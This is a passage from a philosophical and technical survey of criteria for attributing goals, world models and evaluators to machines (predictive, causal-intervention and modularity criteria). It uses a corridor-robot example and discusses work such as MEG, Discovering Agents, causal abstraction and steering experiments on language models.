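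One standard way to avoid choosing the priors by hand is to count every computer program as a possible device and give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs contain a planner that works out the best actions for a goal, so, as Orseau and colleagues note, the agent description can never be ahead by more than the length of the planner. They consider penalising programs that run slowly. Planning would then be penalised in devices but not in agents, and everything might look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. These adjustments are reasonable, but somebody has to choose them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity alone does not pick out a person's real preferences should make us doubt that any neutral measure of length would remove the need for that choice.

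Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and think it should depend on what the observer knows and can compute. The corridor result fits this view. An observer who starts with a short list of goals and no particular expectations about tables will end up strongly favouring the agent description, but one who starts with other assumptions may not.

Systems A, B and C get the same score under any priors, because the ten choices are the only facts about a system that the calculation uses, and all three systems make the same choices.

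### Attributions that always succeed

A different approach requires only that an attribution be consistent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study systems that act as if they were agents, and leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more. They describe a system's beliefs and goal together, as an imagined environment that gives a success signal at certain moments. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. An observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if its policy is the best possible one for the imagined environment. This environment need not resemble the real one, since the system may have false beliefs.

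Attributed beliefs have to change sensibly as the system learns more, but the framework gives a slightly odd result. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering room X, and otherwise enters room Y without having succeeded. It can't tell the rooms apart, and a different lever brings success in each. The agent should pull the lever for Y, although it is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded and its choice of lever makes no difference. It therefore acts as if it were sure of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that attributed beliefs can follow Bayes' rule if the observer also assumes, at each step, that success has not happened yet, though this can fail for agents with limited memory.

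Their main result, that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best policy for some imagined environment, is less favourable to the criterion. One such environment makes success impossible after any departure from the policy. This is the trivial construction again, except that the system now "believes" it must act exactly as it does. McGregor and colleagues point out that the result challenges any attempt to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, and they name Orseau and colleagues' method as one such attempt.

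*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state of a machine a belief about some outside world, expressed as a probability distribution. The map is consistent if, after every input, the new state's belief is the one that Bayes' theorem requires given the old belief and that input.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also attribute goals to systems. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and has to act on its beliefs about it. A machine passes their test if its states map consistently to beliefs and its outputs are the optimal actions given those beliefs. In their worked example, the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if m is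 below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If we read m as the probability that the hidden state of the world is 1, each input updates that probability correctly, and 0.1188 is the point at which the best action changes. Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know how the machine works and check whether the interpretation fits, whereas Dennett compares predictions.

System B passes this test, which shows that a table can satisfy a test that refers to internal states. We can treat the row it is currently reading as its internal state, and map the row "cell 3, charger at cell 5" to certainty that the robot is in cell 3 and the charger in cell 5. Each new observation then selects the row that maps to the correct new belief, and the action stored there is the best one for reaching the charger.

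Every deterministic machine passes. We can take the hidden world to be an exact copy of the machine's internal state, and set the reward to 1 for whatever the machine outputs in that state and 0 for anything else. The machine is then always certain and correct about the state of this world, and always acts optimally. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for a consistent Bayesian interpretation as relatively weak, and note that a system with one such interpretation will have others.

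This would defeat a criterion that required only a consistent interpretation. But Dennett's version requires the attribution to predict better or more briefly than its rivals, and an imagined world that copies the machine's states makes prediction no easier. McGregor and colleagues agree that such attributions are rarely if ever useful, and list the lack of any way to rank attributions as a crucial gap in their framework. They suspect that the solution involves limits on memory and computation. Orseau and colleagues' method ranks attributions, but only through its priors. Another remedy, which Biehl and Virgo treat as a special case, is to require the attributed model to match the system's real surroundings. This rules out the copied world, but it also rules out systems with mistaken beliefs, which are among those we most want to describe.

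### An amount of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far a system is goal-directed, where Orseau and colleagues ask how likely it is to be an agent. They begin with a causal model of the situation, meaning a diagram of which variables affect which. The observer picks out a decision and a utility function that may depend on its results. For each level of average utility that some policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of imaginary agents, from clumsy to expert, with no assumptions beyond their level of success. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the predictive accuracy of whichever imaginary agent best predicts the real system, minus the accuracy of random guessing. For a single decision with n options it is

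MEG = max E[ log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where d is the action that the system takes, s is what it observes, q is the policy of an imaginary agent, and the maximum is over all of these policies.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary agent that best predicts the mouse also gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has an average of −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

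Suppose the corridor robot's ten situations are equally likely, and the utility of a move is how close the resulting cell is to the charger. The best imaginary agent predicts eight of the ten choices with certainty. In the other two, the robot is at the charger, where staying and walking into the wall are equally good, so the agent gives the robot's choice a probability of one half. Systems A, B and C all score 0.96, out of a possible 1.10 for three options.

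MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method from earlier research lacks this property. It fixes how sharply an agent responds to differences in utility, so a mouse that always got the cheese would appear to want it more if we doubled every utility. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function that it cannot affect. However, the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

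MEG can also handle a set of possible utility functions, which is useful when we don't know what goal a system might have. The set has to be limited, or every deterministic policy would get the maximum score.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they direct much of their argument at MEG. Some of their objections rely on cases in which the system can't affect the outcome. If the grid contains no cheese, or if the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, then wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, and we can't tell a mouse pursuing its goal from one that isn't. MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict behaviour from a goal. In these cases the goal doesn't help us predict anything, so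 the score is 0, which seems right. The same cases would be a problem for a measure of how close behaviour comes to the optimum. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves regard objections of this type as easy to address.

They have a stronger point when they ask what exactly the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and it might not want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. The goal in the corridor is ambiguous in the same way. "Reach the charger" and "reach the end that the lamp points to" predict the same behavior in all ten situations, so they get the same score. If someone rewired the lamp to show the wrong end, the predictions would differ, and one more observation would settle which was right. Many questions about what a system really wants are about situations nobody has put it in yet, and experiments can answer them.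 But there will always be further distinctions that no experiment has yet tested.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out a problem with multiple agents. If two mice share the grid and each watches the other while choosing where to go, their decisions depend on each other. The diagram then has a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation required grows exponentially. This limits what the measure can do today, especially for AI systems that interact with people and with each other. It gives no reason to think that the mice have no goals, because, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, a failure to measure something may only show that the model is inadequate.

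Rajcic and Søgaard also do not expect a search for goals inside the system to do better. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because it used tiny networks and looked at their weights without running them. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the type of classifier may explain the result.

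Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework that someone uses to model it. Orseau and colleagues would agree, since their paper is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency". But a score can be relative to a framework and still be a matter of fact. Once we have fixed the ten goals, the tables and the priors, 5,905 to 1 is the right answer, and a robot that moved at random would almost certainly get a different one. Dennett had already accepted that two observers could find different and equally real patterns in the same person, but he denied that just any pattern will do. He remarks that astrologers also have an elaborate system for interpreting events, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on it. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to keep the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use them in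 suitable settings. We can therefore keep the predictive criterion without claiming that each system has a single true goal.

### A machine that only looks up its replies

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues against the criterion, defending the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it. Two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, and still differ in intelligence. His example is a conversation machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all.

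The intentional stance works very well on this machine. If we tell it that the shop is closed and ask whether we should go there for milk, we can predict that it will say no much more easily than by searching the table, so by the criterion it has beliefs. A defender might object that nobody could build it. Even if there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a partner who spoke 20 times could produce 10⁶⁰ different conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. That is a good reason not to worry about meeting such a machine, but it doesn't show that the criterion would judge it correctly, and System B is the same kind of machine with only ten rows.

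*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Its behaviour differs from a person's in at least one way, since the stored conversations end at a fixed length and a person can carry on talking. In the corridor, the difference appears when someone adds a sixth cell, for which System B has no row. A broader test would therefore separate the table from the systems it imitates. But Block can make the stored conversations as long as he likes, and up to that length the behaviour is the same.

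The remaining option is to accept the result, which is the consistent choice for anyone who holds that predictive success is enough. Orseau and colleagues come close to accepting it when they count a purely reactive Go player as a strong candidate for the intentional stance. Treating Systems A and B alike does no harm to someone who only wants to know where the robot will go next, but it matters to someone who wants to change the robot's goal, because that is far easier in System A.

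## The causal criterion: attribution by intervention

By the causal criterion, a robot has a goal if and only if something inside it sets that goal, which is also what anyone who wants to change the goal has to find. Likewise, a system has a world model only if something inside it affects its actions in the way that description implies. The evidence comes from intervening on variables, which means forcing a variable to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream.

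Observation alone can mislead about causes. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Similarly, a pattern inside a network may accompany every decision to turn left without affecting the decision. To test whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the network still turns left.

The causal criterion settles cases that predictive success leaves unclear. Block's conversation machine and System B both behave as if they predicted and ranked outcomes, but neither contains a prediction or a score that anyone could change. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that predictive measures of goal-directedness can give two almost identical policies very different scores if the policies differ in their first action and then spend their time in different places. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals,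 which predict behaviour in many conditions, from goals that happen to fit one set of conditions.

Researchers can record every value in an artificial network and overwrite any of them, which they cannot do in a living brain. Geiger and colleagues note in their paper on computational explanation that the only limit on such experiments is how much computation the tools require.

An experimenter can intervene on a system's environment, for example by reversing the robot's motor, or on its internals. A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

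### Changing how the world responds

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

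The rock example is meant as an objection to Orseau and colleagues' method, which considers only what a system actually does and so might mistake a lucky fit for an attempt to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues also object that when a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress, even though such a simple policy may adapt.

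The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap and it should go left. If the cheese is also usually on the left, it should go right again. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about these changes, perhaps from repeated trials, will adapt each time.

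To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on the other variables. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism behind the mouse's position, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism behind its choice. The experimenter holds all but two mechanisms fixed, varies one of the two and checks whether the other changes. The mouse's decision rule changes with the slipperiness of the ice and with the likely location of the cheese.

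This doesn't yet show whether the mouse cares about its position or about the cheese. The experimenter breaks the link between them, so that the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on its position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The cheese has no further effects to cut off, so the procedure labels it a utility. Finally, the experimenter checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choice affects nothing, and the procedure labels that choice a decision.

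Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Two are demanding: every agent responds optimally to every intervention, and the experimenter can make a variable depend on its causes in any way. Because the theorem covers only ideal agents that know of every change, it doesn't establish how well the procedure would work on a system that adapts slowly or badly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a related theorem, that an agent capable of such optimal adaptation must have learned a causal model of its environment.

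The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse values. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, later objected that nothing in the definition determines what counts as a mechanism. We can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. They also objected that the procedure gives a yes or no where a degree would be more natural, and that it is a theoretical algorithm that researchers can't readily apply. These are good reasons not to treat its output as a neutral reading of the facts. The underlying question, whether a system would act differently if its actions had different results, still makes sense whenever we can say exactly what to change.

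### Does retraining count as adaptation?

Suppose someone reverses the motor of the corridor robot, so that the command "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. The robot is in cell 3 and the charger is in cell 5. System B looks up "right", and the robot rolls to cell 2 and then to cell 1, where it pushes against the wall indefinitely. Systems A and C do the same, System A because its program still predicts that "right" leads from cell 3 to cell 4.

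The three systems had to get the same result. Reversing the motor changes which of the ten observations the robot receives next, but all three systems respond to each observation in the same way. A change to the corridor can distinguish them only if it produces a new kind of observation or if the systems are allowed to learn.

If retrained with the reversed motor, System C would presumably learn to reach the charger again. Whether this counts depends on what we call the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By the definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The same goes for most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The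 finished policy would not change in a different environment, but the training process would produce a different policy there.

Kenton and colleagues think that the wider system is often the relevant one for detecting goal-directed behaviour. Their example is a content recommender that might push its users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. But if developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender and its training process together would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

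Adaptation through retraining is the wrong evidence for what a trained system contains. System B could also be adapted this way, since whoever maintains the table could swap "left" and "right" in the eight rows that contain them. Such adaptation shows that the training process responds to results, which it can do even if the policy it produces doesn't predict or rank them.

Failing the test doesn't show that a system lacks a world model, either. System A predicts and ranks at every step, but it fails because its prediction is now false and nothing corrects it. A version of System A that updated its predictor whenever the robot ended up in an unexpected cell would pass, because it could infer from a single move to cell 2 that the commands were swapped. But a table with twenty rows and a sensor for the motor's direction would also adapt to this particular change, without predicting anything.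 Passing is good evidence only if a system adapts to many changes that nobody prepared it for.

A language model is hard to classify because, even if its weights are fixed, it can read a message that the motor is reversed and then give different commands. We can count the message as part of the observation, in which case the policy is unchanged and only the input is new, or we can treat the model's behaviour after the message as a new decision rule, in which case the model has adapted. Either way, the response needs no retraining, so it is evidence about the model itself.

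Kenton and colleagues also apply their procedure to the parts of a single system. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. If an experimenter changes what the actions lead to, the critic's estimates change. The actor's rule doesn't change as long as the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, so the actor responds to consequences only through the critic. The engineers labelled these parts in advance, but nobody has labelled the parts of a network like System C.

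### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that we can explain everything a neural network does in terms of its weights and the functions its neurons compute, so in one sense we already know every causal fact about it. But people cannot see from all those numbers whether the network follows some simpler procedure. Causal abstraction is a relation between a network and a simpler algorithm that holds when interventions on one match interventions on the other.

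Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, say two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike in the sense that both match or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. If we code the four pictures as x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, a simple algorithm for the task has three steps:

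- P = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise
- Q = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise
- Answer = 1 ("yes") if P = Q, and 0 ("no") otherwise

They then build by hand a small network that does the same job. Its first layer has four neurons. Two of them compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. If the first two pictures match, the first two neurons are both 0, and if not, exactly one is 1. So we can determine P by checking whether those two neurons are equal, and Q by checking the other two. The later layers combine the results into an output of 0 for "yes" and a positive number for "no".

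Call the network L and the algorithm H. The translation map τ turns the values of the network's neurons into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω matches each intervention i on the network with one on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run gives the values that result from running the network or the algorithm after the intervention. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same place.

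Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so P = 1, Q = 0 and the answer is "no". If we force Q to 1 in the algorithm, the answer becomes "yes". To make the same change in the network, we run it on a different input in which the second pair matches, copy the values of the two neurons that correspond to Q, and paste them into the original run. This is called an interchange intervention. The pasted values are both 0, and the network's answer also becomes "yes". Copying values from a real run ensures that the neurons only take on values that some input could produce.

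Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and other researchers had earlier studied a network that learned a version of the task from examples, and they could not find separate groups for P and Q. When they rotated the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activity, they found both variables, each spread over many neurons. The translation map therefore has to be somewhat flexible, but if it could take any form, the test would be trivial.

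In the corridor, the algorithm to match predicts the result of each action, scores each prediction and chooses the action with the highest score. System A implements this algorithm by construction. To show that System C implements it, researchers would have to find a translation map and then check that interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm implies.

### When an internal state represents something

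If a network implements the matching algorithm, we naturally want to say that some of its neurons represent whether the faces match. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a claim of this kind, from earlier work by Harding, who is one of them:

- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to do the task.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the property.

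Q meets all three. Its value normally indicates whether the faces match, and the circuit's answer depends on that value. Q can also be wrong. If someone forces it to 0 when both faces are smiling, the circuit treats the faces as different and gives the wrong answer.

The predicted cell in System A also qualifies. Its value normally matches the robot's next position, and the program uses it to choose a command. After someone reverses the motor, the program predicts cell 4 but the robot arrives in cell 2, so the prediction can be wrong. System B issues the same command but contains no prediction that could be false.

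Misrepresentation is harder to establish in a network that only roughly matches an algorithm. Suppose that one pair of different faces puts a trained network into the state that usually goes with matching faces, and it answers wrongly. We could say that the network misrepresents this pair, or that it correctly computes a slightly different property, "the same, or this particular pair". The second description would fit the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues recognise that we can call the answer an error only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm. They suggest reasons for preferring it, such as better predictions in new cases, or that some larger system treats the answer as a mistake and corrects it. The causal criterion therefore still relies on a judgement about which descriptions are useful, much as Dennett's does when he separates a pattern from its noise.

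### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues turn similar ideas into a definition that experimenters can apply to a network. They split the network's computation in two. The first part, f₁, takes the input to the activity of some middle layer, and the second part, f₂, takes that activity to the output. A function α describes how the world produces the input. The layer contains a world model M if there are two further functions, φ and g, such that for every state w of the world

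φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ simplifies the real world into a state of the model, and g reads the state of the model off the layer. The equation requires the two to agree.

Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative so well that it was among the best sentiment detectors of the time. The table shows how this neuron fits the definition, next to a world model we might find in System C.

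| Symbol | Meaning | Sentiment neuron | Possible example in System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | State of the world | Reviewers and their feelings | Robot, corridor and charger |
| α | How the world produces input | Writing and collecting reviews | The robot's sensors |
| M | Simplified state | The writer's sentiment | Distance to the charger |
| φ | From world to simplified state | A person's judgement of the review | Counting the cells |
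| g | From the layer to simplified state | The value of one neuron | A linear formula |

Both φ and g have to be simple. If g could be any function, we could apply an arbitrary formula to the layer, call the result M and define φ to fit. A very complicated g might also perform all the interesting computation itself, so finding it would tell us little about the network. Li and colleagues therefore restrict g to a class chosen in advance, such as linear functions or the values of single neurons. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, they accept a φ that people can understand and compute, and they admit that this standard is vague.

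Three further conditions rule out uninteresting cases. A world model is "learned" if no function as simple as g could read it directly from the input. In the corridor, the signed distance from the robot to the charger is the charger's cell number minus the robot's. A linear formula can compute this from the robot's cell and the lamp, so finding it in a middle layer would show nothing about what the network had computed. No linear formula can compute the unsigned distance from the input, however, because a step to the right increases it when the charger is in cell 1 and decreases it when the charger is in cell 5.

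Counts of which words occur near each other already give a rough linear map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the linear representations of geography other researchers have found inside language models are not yet proof of a learned world model.

A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function could read it from the output. The charger's direction fails this condition because it can be read from the robot's action. The charger's distance meets it, since the action is "right" whether the charger is one cell to the right or four.

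Finally, a world model is "causal" if the output depends on it. In the strictest version, M determines the whole output. This is too much to expect of large networks, so Li and colleagues also allow M to determine only some aspect of the output. When Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at 0 while the network generated text, the text came out negative, and when they held it at 1, the text came out positive. The neuron affects the tone of the text that follows, though it doesn't determine the next character. A later analysis cast doubt on its role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider the results unclear.

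The need for an intervention is easy to miss in the formal definition. The robot stays still when its distance from the charger is 0 and moves otherwise, so on ordinary inputs any accurate reading of the distance will match what the robot does, even if the rest of the network does not use that reading. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the relation on states of the layer that no ordinary input produces. In System C, an experimenter could put the robot in cell 3, alter the layer until g gives a distance of 0, and see whether the robot stays still.

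Li and colleagues expect real networks to satisfy these equations only approximately. They also suspect that a general-purpose network will at best have world models that work for certain kinds of input.

Their definition covers only the current state of the world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also requires a world model to include the effects of the agent's actions. We could extend Li and colleagues' definition by requiring a separate reading for each action a, which gives the simplified state that would follow from a. To show that these readings are causal, an experimenter would change one of them and check whether the system chose as if the new prediction were true. System A passes this test, because a false prediction about cell 4 made the robot stay in cell 3.

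### A test for an evaluator

Li and colleagues have no corresponding test for an evaluator, but the same approach supplies one:

1. Find simple readings for the predicted outcome of each action and for the score of each outcome.
2. Choose one outcome and a new score for it. Work out what the system should do in every situation if it ranked outcomes with the new score.
3. Overwrite the score inside the system and leave its predictions alone.
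4. Compare its actions with the ones worked out in advance.

When the charger in System A is in cell 5, cells 1 to 5 have scores of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. If we then overwrite cell 2's score with +1, cell 2 has the highest score in the corridor.

| Robot's cell | Action before | Action that the new score implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right |
| 2 | right | stay |
| 3 | right | left |
| 4 | right | right |
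| 5 | stay | stay |

System A takes exactly these actions. The robot looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't turn back from cell 4 toward cell 2, which is two steps away. The test also covers smaller changes. If we raise the score of cell 2 only to −1.5, a robot in cell 2 should stay, because cell 3 scores −2. A robot in cell 3 should still go right, because cell 4 scores −1.

System B has no scores. An experimenter could replace "right" with "left" in the row for cell 3, but a robot in cell 2 would still go right. To reproduce the pattern in the table, she would have to work out for herself which rows to change, then edit both.

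A modified System B shows why the test has to cover every situation. Suppose each row contains three numbers, 1 for the stored action and 0 for the other two, and the robot takes the action with the highest number. This is the trivial evaluator from the triviality objection. If someone changes the number for "left" to 2 in the row for cell 3, the robot goes left there. Anyone who checked only whether changing a score changed the choice would conclude that the machine had an evaluator. But the number applies only to an action in that row, so changing it doesn't affect what the robot does in cell 2. A score for an outcome should affect every choice in which that outcome is available.

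The same distinction applies to a model-free system that stores a value for each action in each state. Changing a value can change what the system does, but the values rank actions rather than predicted outcomes. That could be enough for an argument that requires only some ranking of actions, but not for an argument about planning.

### Steering experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to intervene on something like value in language models, often by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) used the difference between a model's average activity for pleasure and for pain. Adding or subtracting this pattern shifted the model's preference between two options in a consistent direction, but only modestly. Small amounts had almost no effect, and the reported shifts came from much larger ones.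 As a check, the model was also steered along a pattern directly aligned with its output, which had a much larger effect. A changed choice is therefore not enough to show that the model has evaluated anything, because pushing on the output will change the choice either way.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with games. Steering along a direction associated with incentives had only a weak effect on how strongly models preferred one action to another, and only in some cases. In some games, the models already favoured one action so heavily that their preference for it could hardly increase.

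A network may also contain information about value in one place and respond to edits in another. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes edits to a model's internal activity that are associated with value and can change which action the model prefers. To steer a model during a task, the paper combines these edits with a trained readout that identifies the better action, and the two can operate at different layers. Under the three conditions for representation, such a readout shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To show that a model has an evaluator, an experimenter would need to find a single variable that carries the score and changes the choice when overwritten.

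The experiment closest to the evaluator test is in *The Value Axis* (2026), which identifies a direction in the activity of language models that seems to reflect whether the model is on the right track. Steering along this direction changes the model's stated confidence and how often it backtracks. Training a model to prefer a certain word also raises the word's value on this axis. But when the experimenters raised the value of one option within the user's message, the model did not choose that option more often. This is evidence against the idea that the model chooses by comparing the values at the options' words in that message. It doesn't rule out an evaluator elsewhere, since the rise in value from training did not appear in the user's message either.

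## The modularity criterion: attribution by separable parts

Under the modularity criterion, a system contains a world model and an evaluator only if they are separate parts, so that an engineer could change either one and keep the other. In a chess program, for example, an engineer can change how positions are scored without changing the code for the rules, or correct a mistake in the castling rule without changing the scoring.

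The modularity criterion is stricter than the causal criterion. A version of System A could have a separate copy of its predictor for each destination, one for cell 1 and one for cell 5. Both copies make predictions that affect what the robot does, and overwriting a prediction or a score changes the robot's actions as it should. But if someone reverses the motor, an engineer has to correct both copies, and to send the robot to cell 3, she has to add a third.

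Separate parts are valuable because they can combine in new ways. To pursue ten goals in ten different corridors, a robot with separate parts needs ten evaluators, one for each goal, and ten predictors, one for each corridor. A robot with lookup tables needs 100 tables, one for each pairing of goal and corridor. Adding an eleventh goal in all ten corridors would take one more evaluator with separate parts, but ten more tables with lookup tables. Similarly, when we say a woman knows her way around a town, we usually mean she could use what she knows for any errand. If she could only get from her house to the bakery, we would be more inclined to call it a habit.

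### Swapping one part at a time

The swap test replaces one part, leaves the other alone, and checks whether the system does what the new combination should do. Reversing the sign of System A's score was one such swap. Other changes are just as easy in System A, while the work in System B varies:

| Change wanted | Edit to System A | Rows to rewrite in System B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the end away from the charger | Reverse the sign of the score | 10 |
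| Go to cell 3 | Score closeness to cell 3 | 6 |
| Go to cell 5, whatever the lamp shows | Score closeness to cell 5 | 5 |
| Reach the charger with a reversed motor | Exchange the predictions for left and right | 8 |

The first three edits change only the evaluator, and the last changes only the predictor.

Counting edits can mislead, though. If someone crosses the wires from the lamp, System B reads "charger at cell 1" when the charger is at cell 5, and vice versa, so it goes to the far end without a change to any row. Waiting in cell 3 is a better test goal because crossing the wires can't achieve it. The table's only entries for cell 3 are "left" and "right", and these must be changed for the robot to stay there.

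A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input along with its observations, so a user can change the goal without editing the system. This does not show that the system has separate parts, because a lookup table with 50 rows, ten for each of five goals, could do the same. The table would have no output for a sixth goal. To find out whether a goal-conditioned policy has an evaluator in the modular sense, an experimenter has to test it on goals it was not prepared for, or find the parts and change them.

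### Wentworth's boundaries

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth's conjecture about systems that robustly steer the world requires the search process and the world model to be separable parts. Each must be mostly isolated from the rest of the system and interact with it only through set inputs and outputs.

He makes "mostly isolated" more exact with the idea of a Markov blanket. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for a set A if, once we know B, nothing else tells us anything more about A:

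P(A | B, R) = P(A | B)

Here R stands for all the remaining variables. In snakes and ladders, for example, once we know a counter's current position, knowing its earlier moves doesn't help us predict where it may go next. The current position is therefore a blanket between the counter's past and its future.

For the search process, A is everything that happens inside it, and B consists of the goal it receives, the plan it produces, the queries it sends to the world model, and the answers it gets back. Someone who knew all of B for System A would learn nothing more about its search from the lamp or the wheels.

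The boundary is statistical, so it can survive some physical interference. Wentworth's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in his brain's world model. The ray crosses the boundary, but its effect is random noise, so it brings in no information from outside.

He also expects the goal to contain pointers into the world model. System A's goal could be "minimize the distance between these two entries", with one pointer to the robot's predicted cell and another to the charger's cell. The evaluator needs no description of the charger, and when the charger moves, the pointer still leads to the right entry. To send the robot somewhere else, an engineer only has to redirect the second pointer.

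Pointers also limit how separate the parts can be. Suppose the engineer installs a more accurate model that records the robot's position in centimetres from the left wall and has no entry for cells. The old pointers no longer refer to anything, and the robot can't pursue its goal until someone works out which entries in the new model correspond to the old ones. The engineer can therefore keep the same goal with a better model only if the two models describe the world in similar enough terms, even if the system's designers built its parts separately.

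Q Home, a commenter on the post, asked whether the system's parts must be physically separable, and why the goal should be outside the world model when the model could include it as another object. The parts don't have to be physically separable, because the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't mention location. A model and a search routine can be scattered across the same computer memory and still exchange information only through queries and answers. The second question is harder, because people have beliefs about what they want. On the modular view, a system may represent its own goal in its world model, but there must also be something that the search process reads as its goal and that an engineer could replace.

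A real system may meet the modularity criterion only partly. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* takes up Scott Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. It proposes a numerical degree of agent structure and suggests that a lookup table might score 0, but it does not yet give a method for calculating the number.

### An explicitly represented objective

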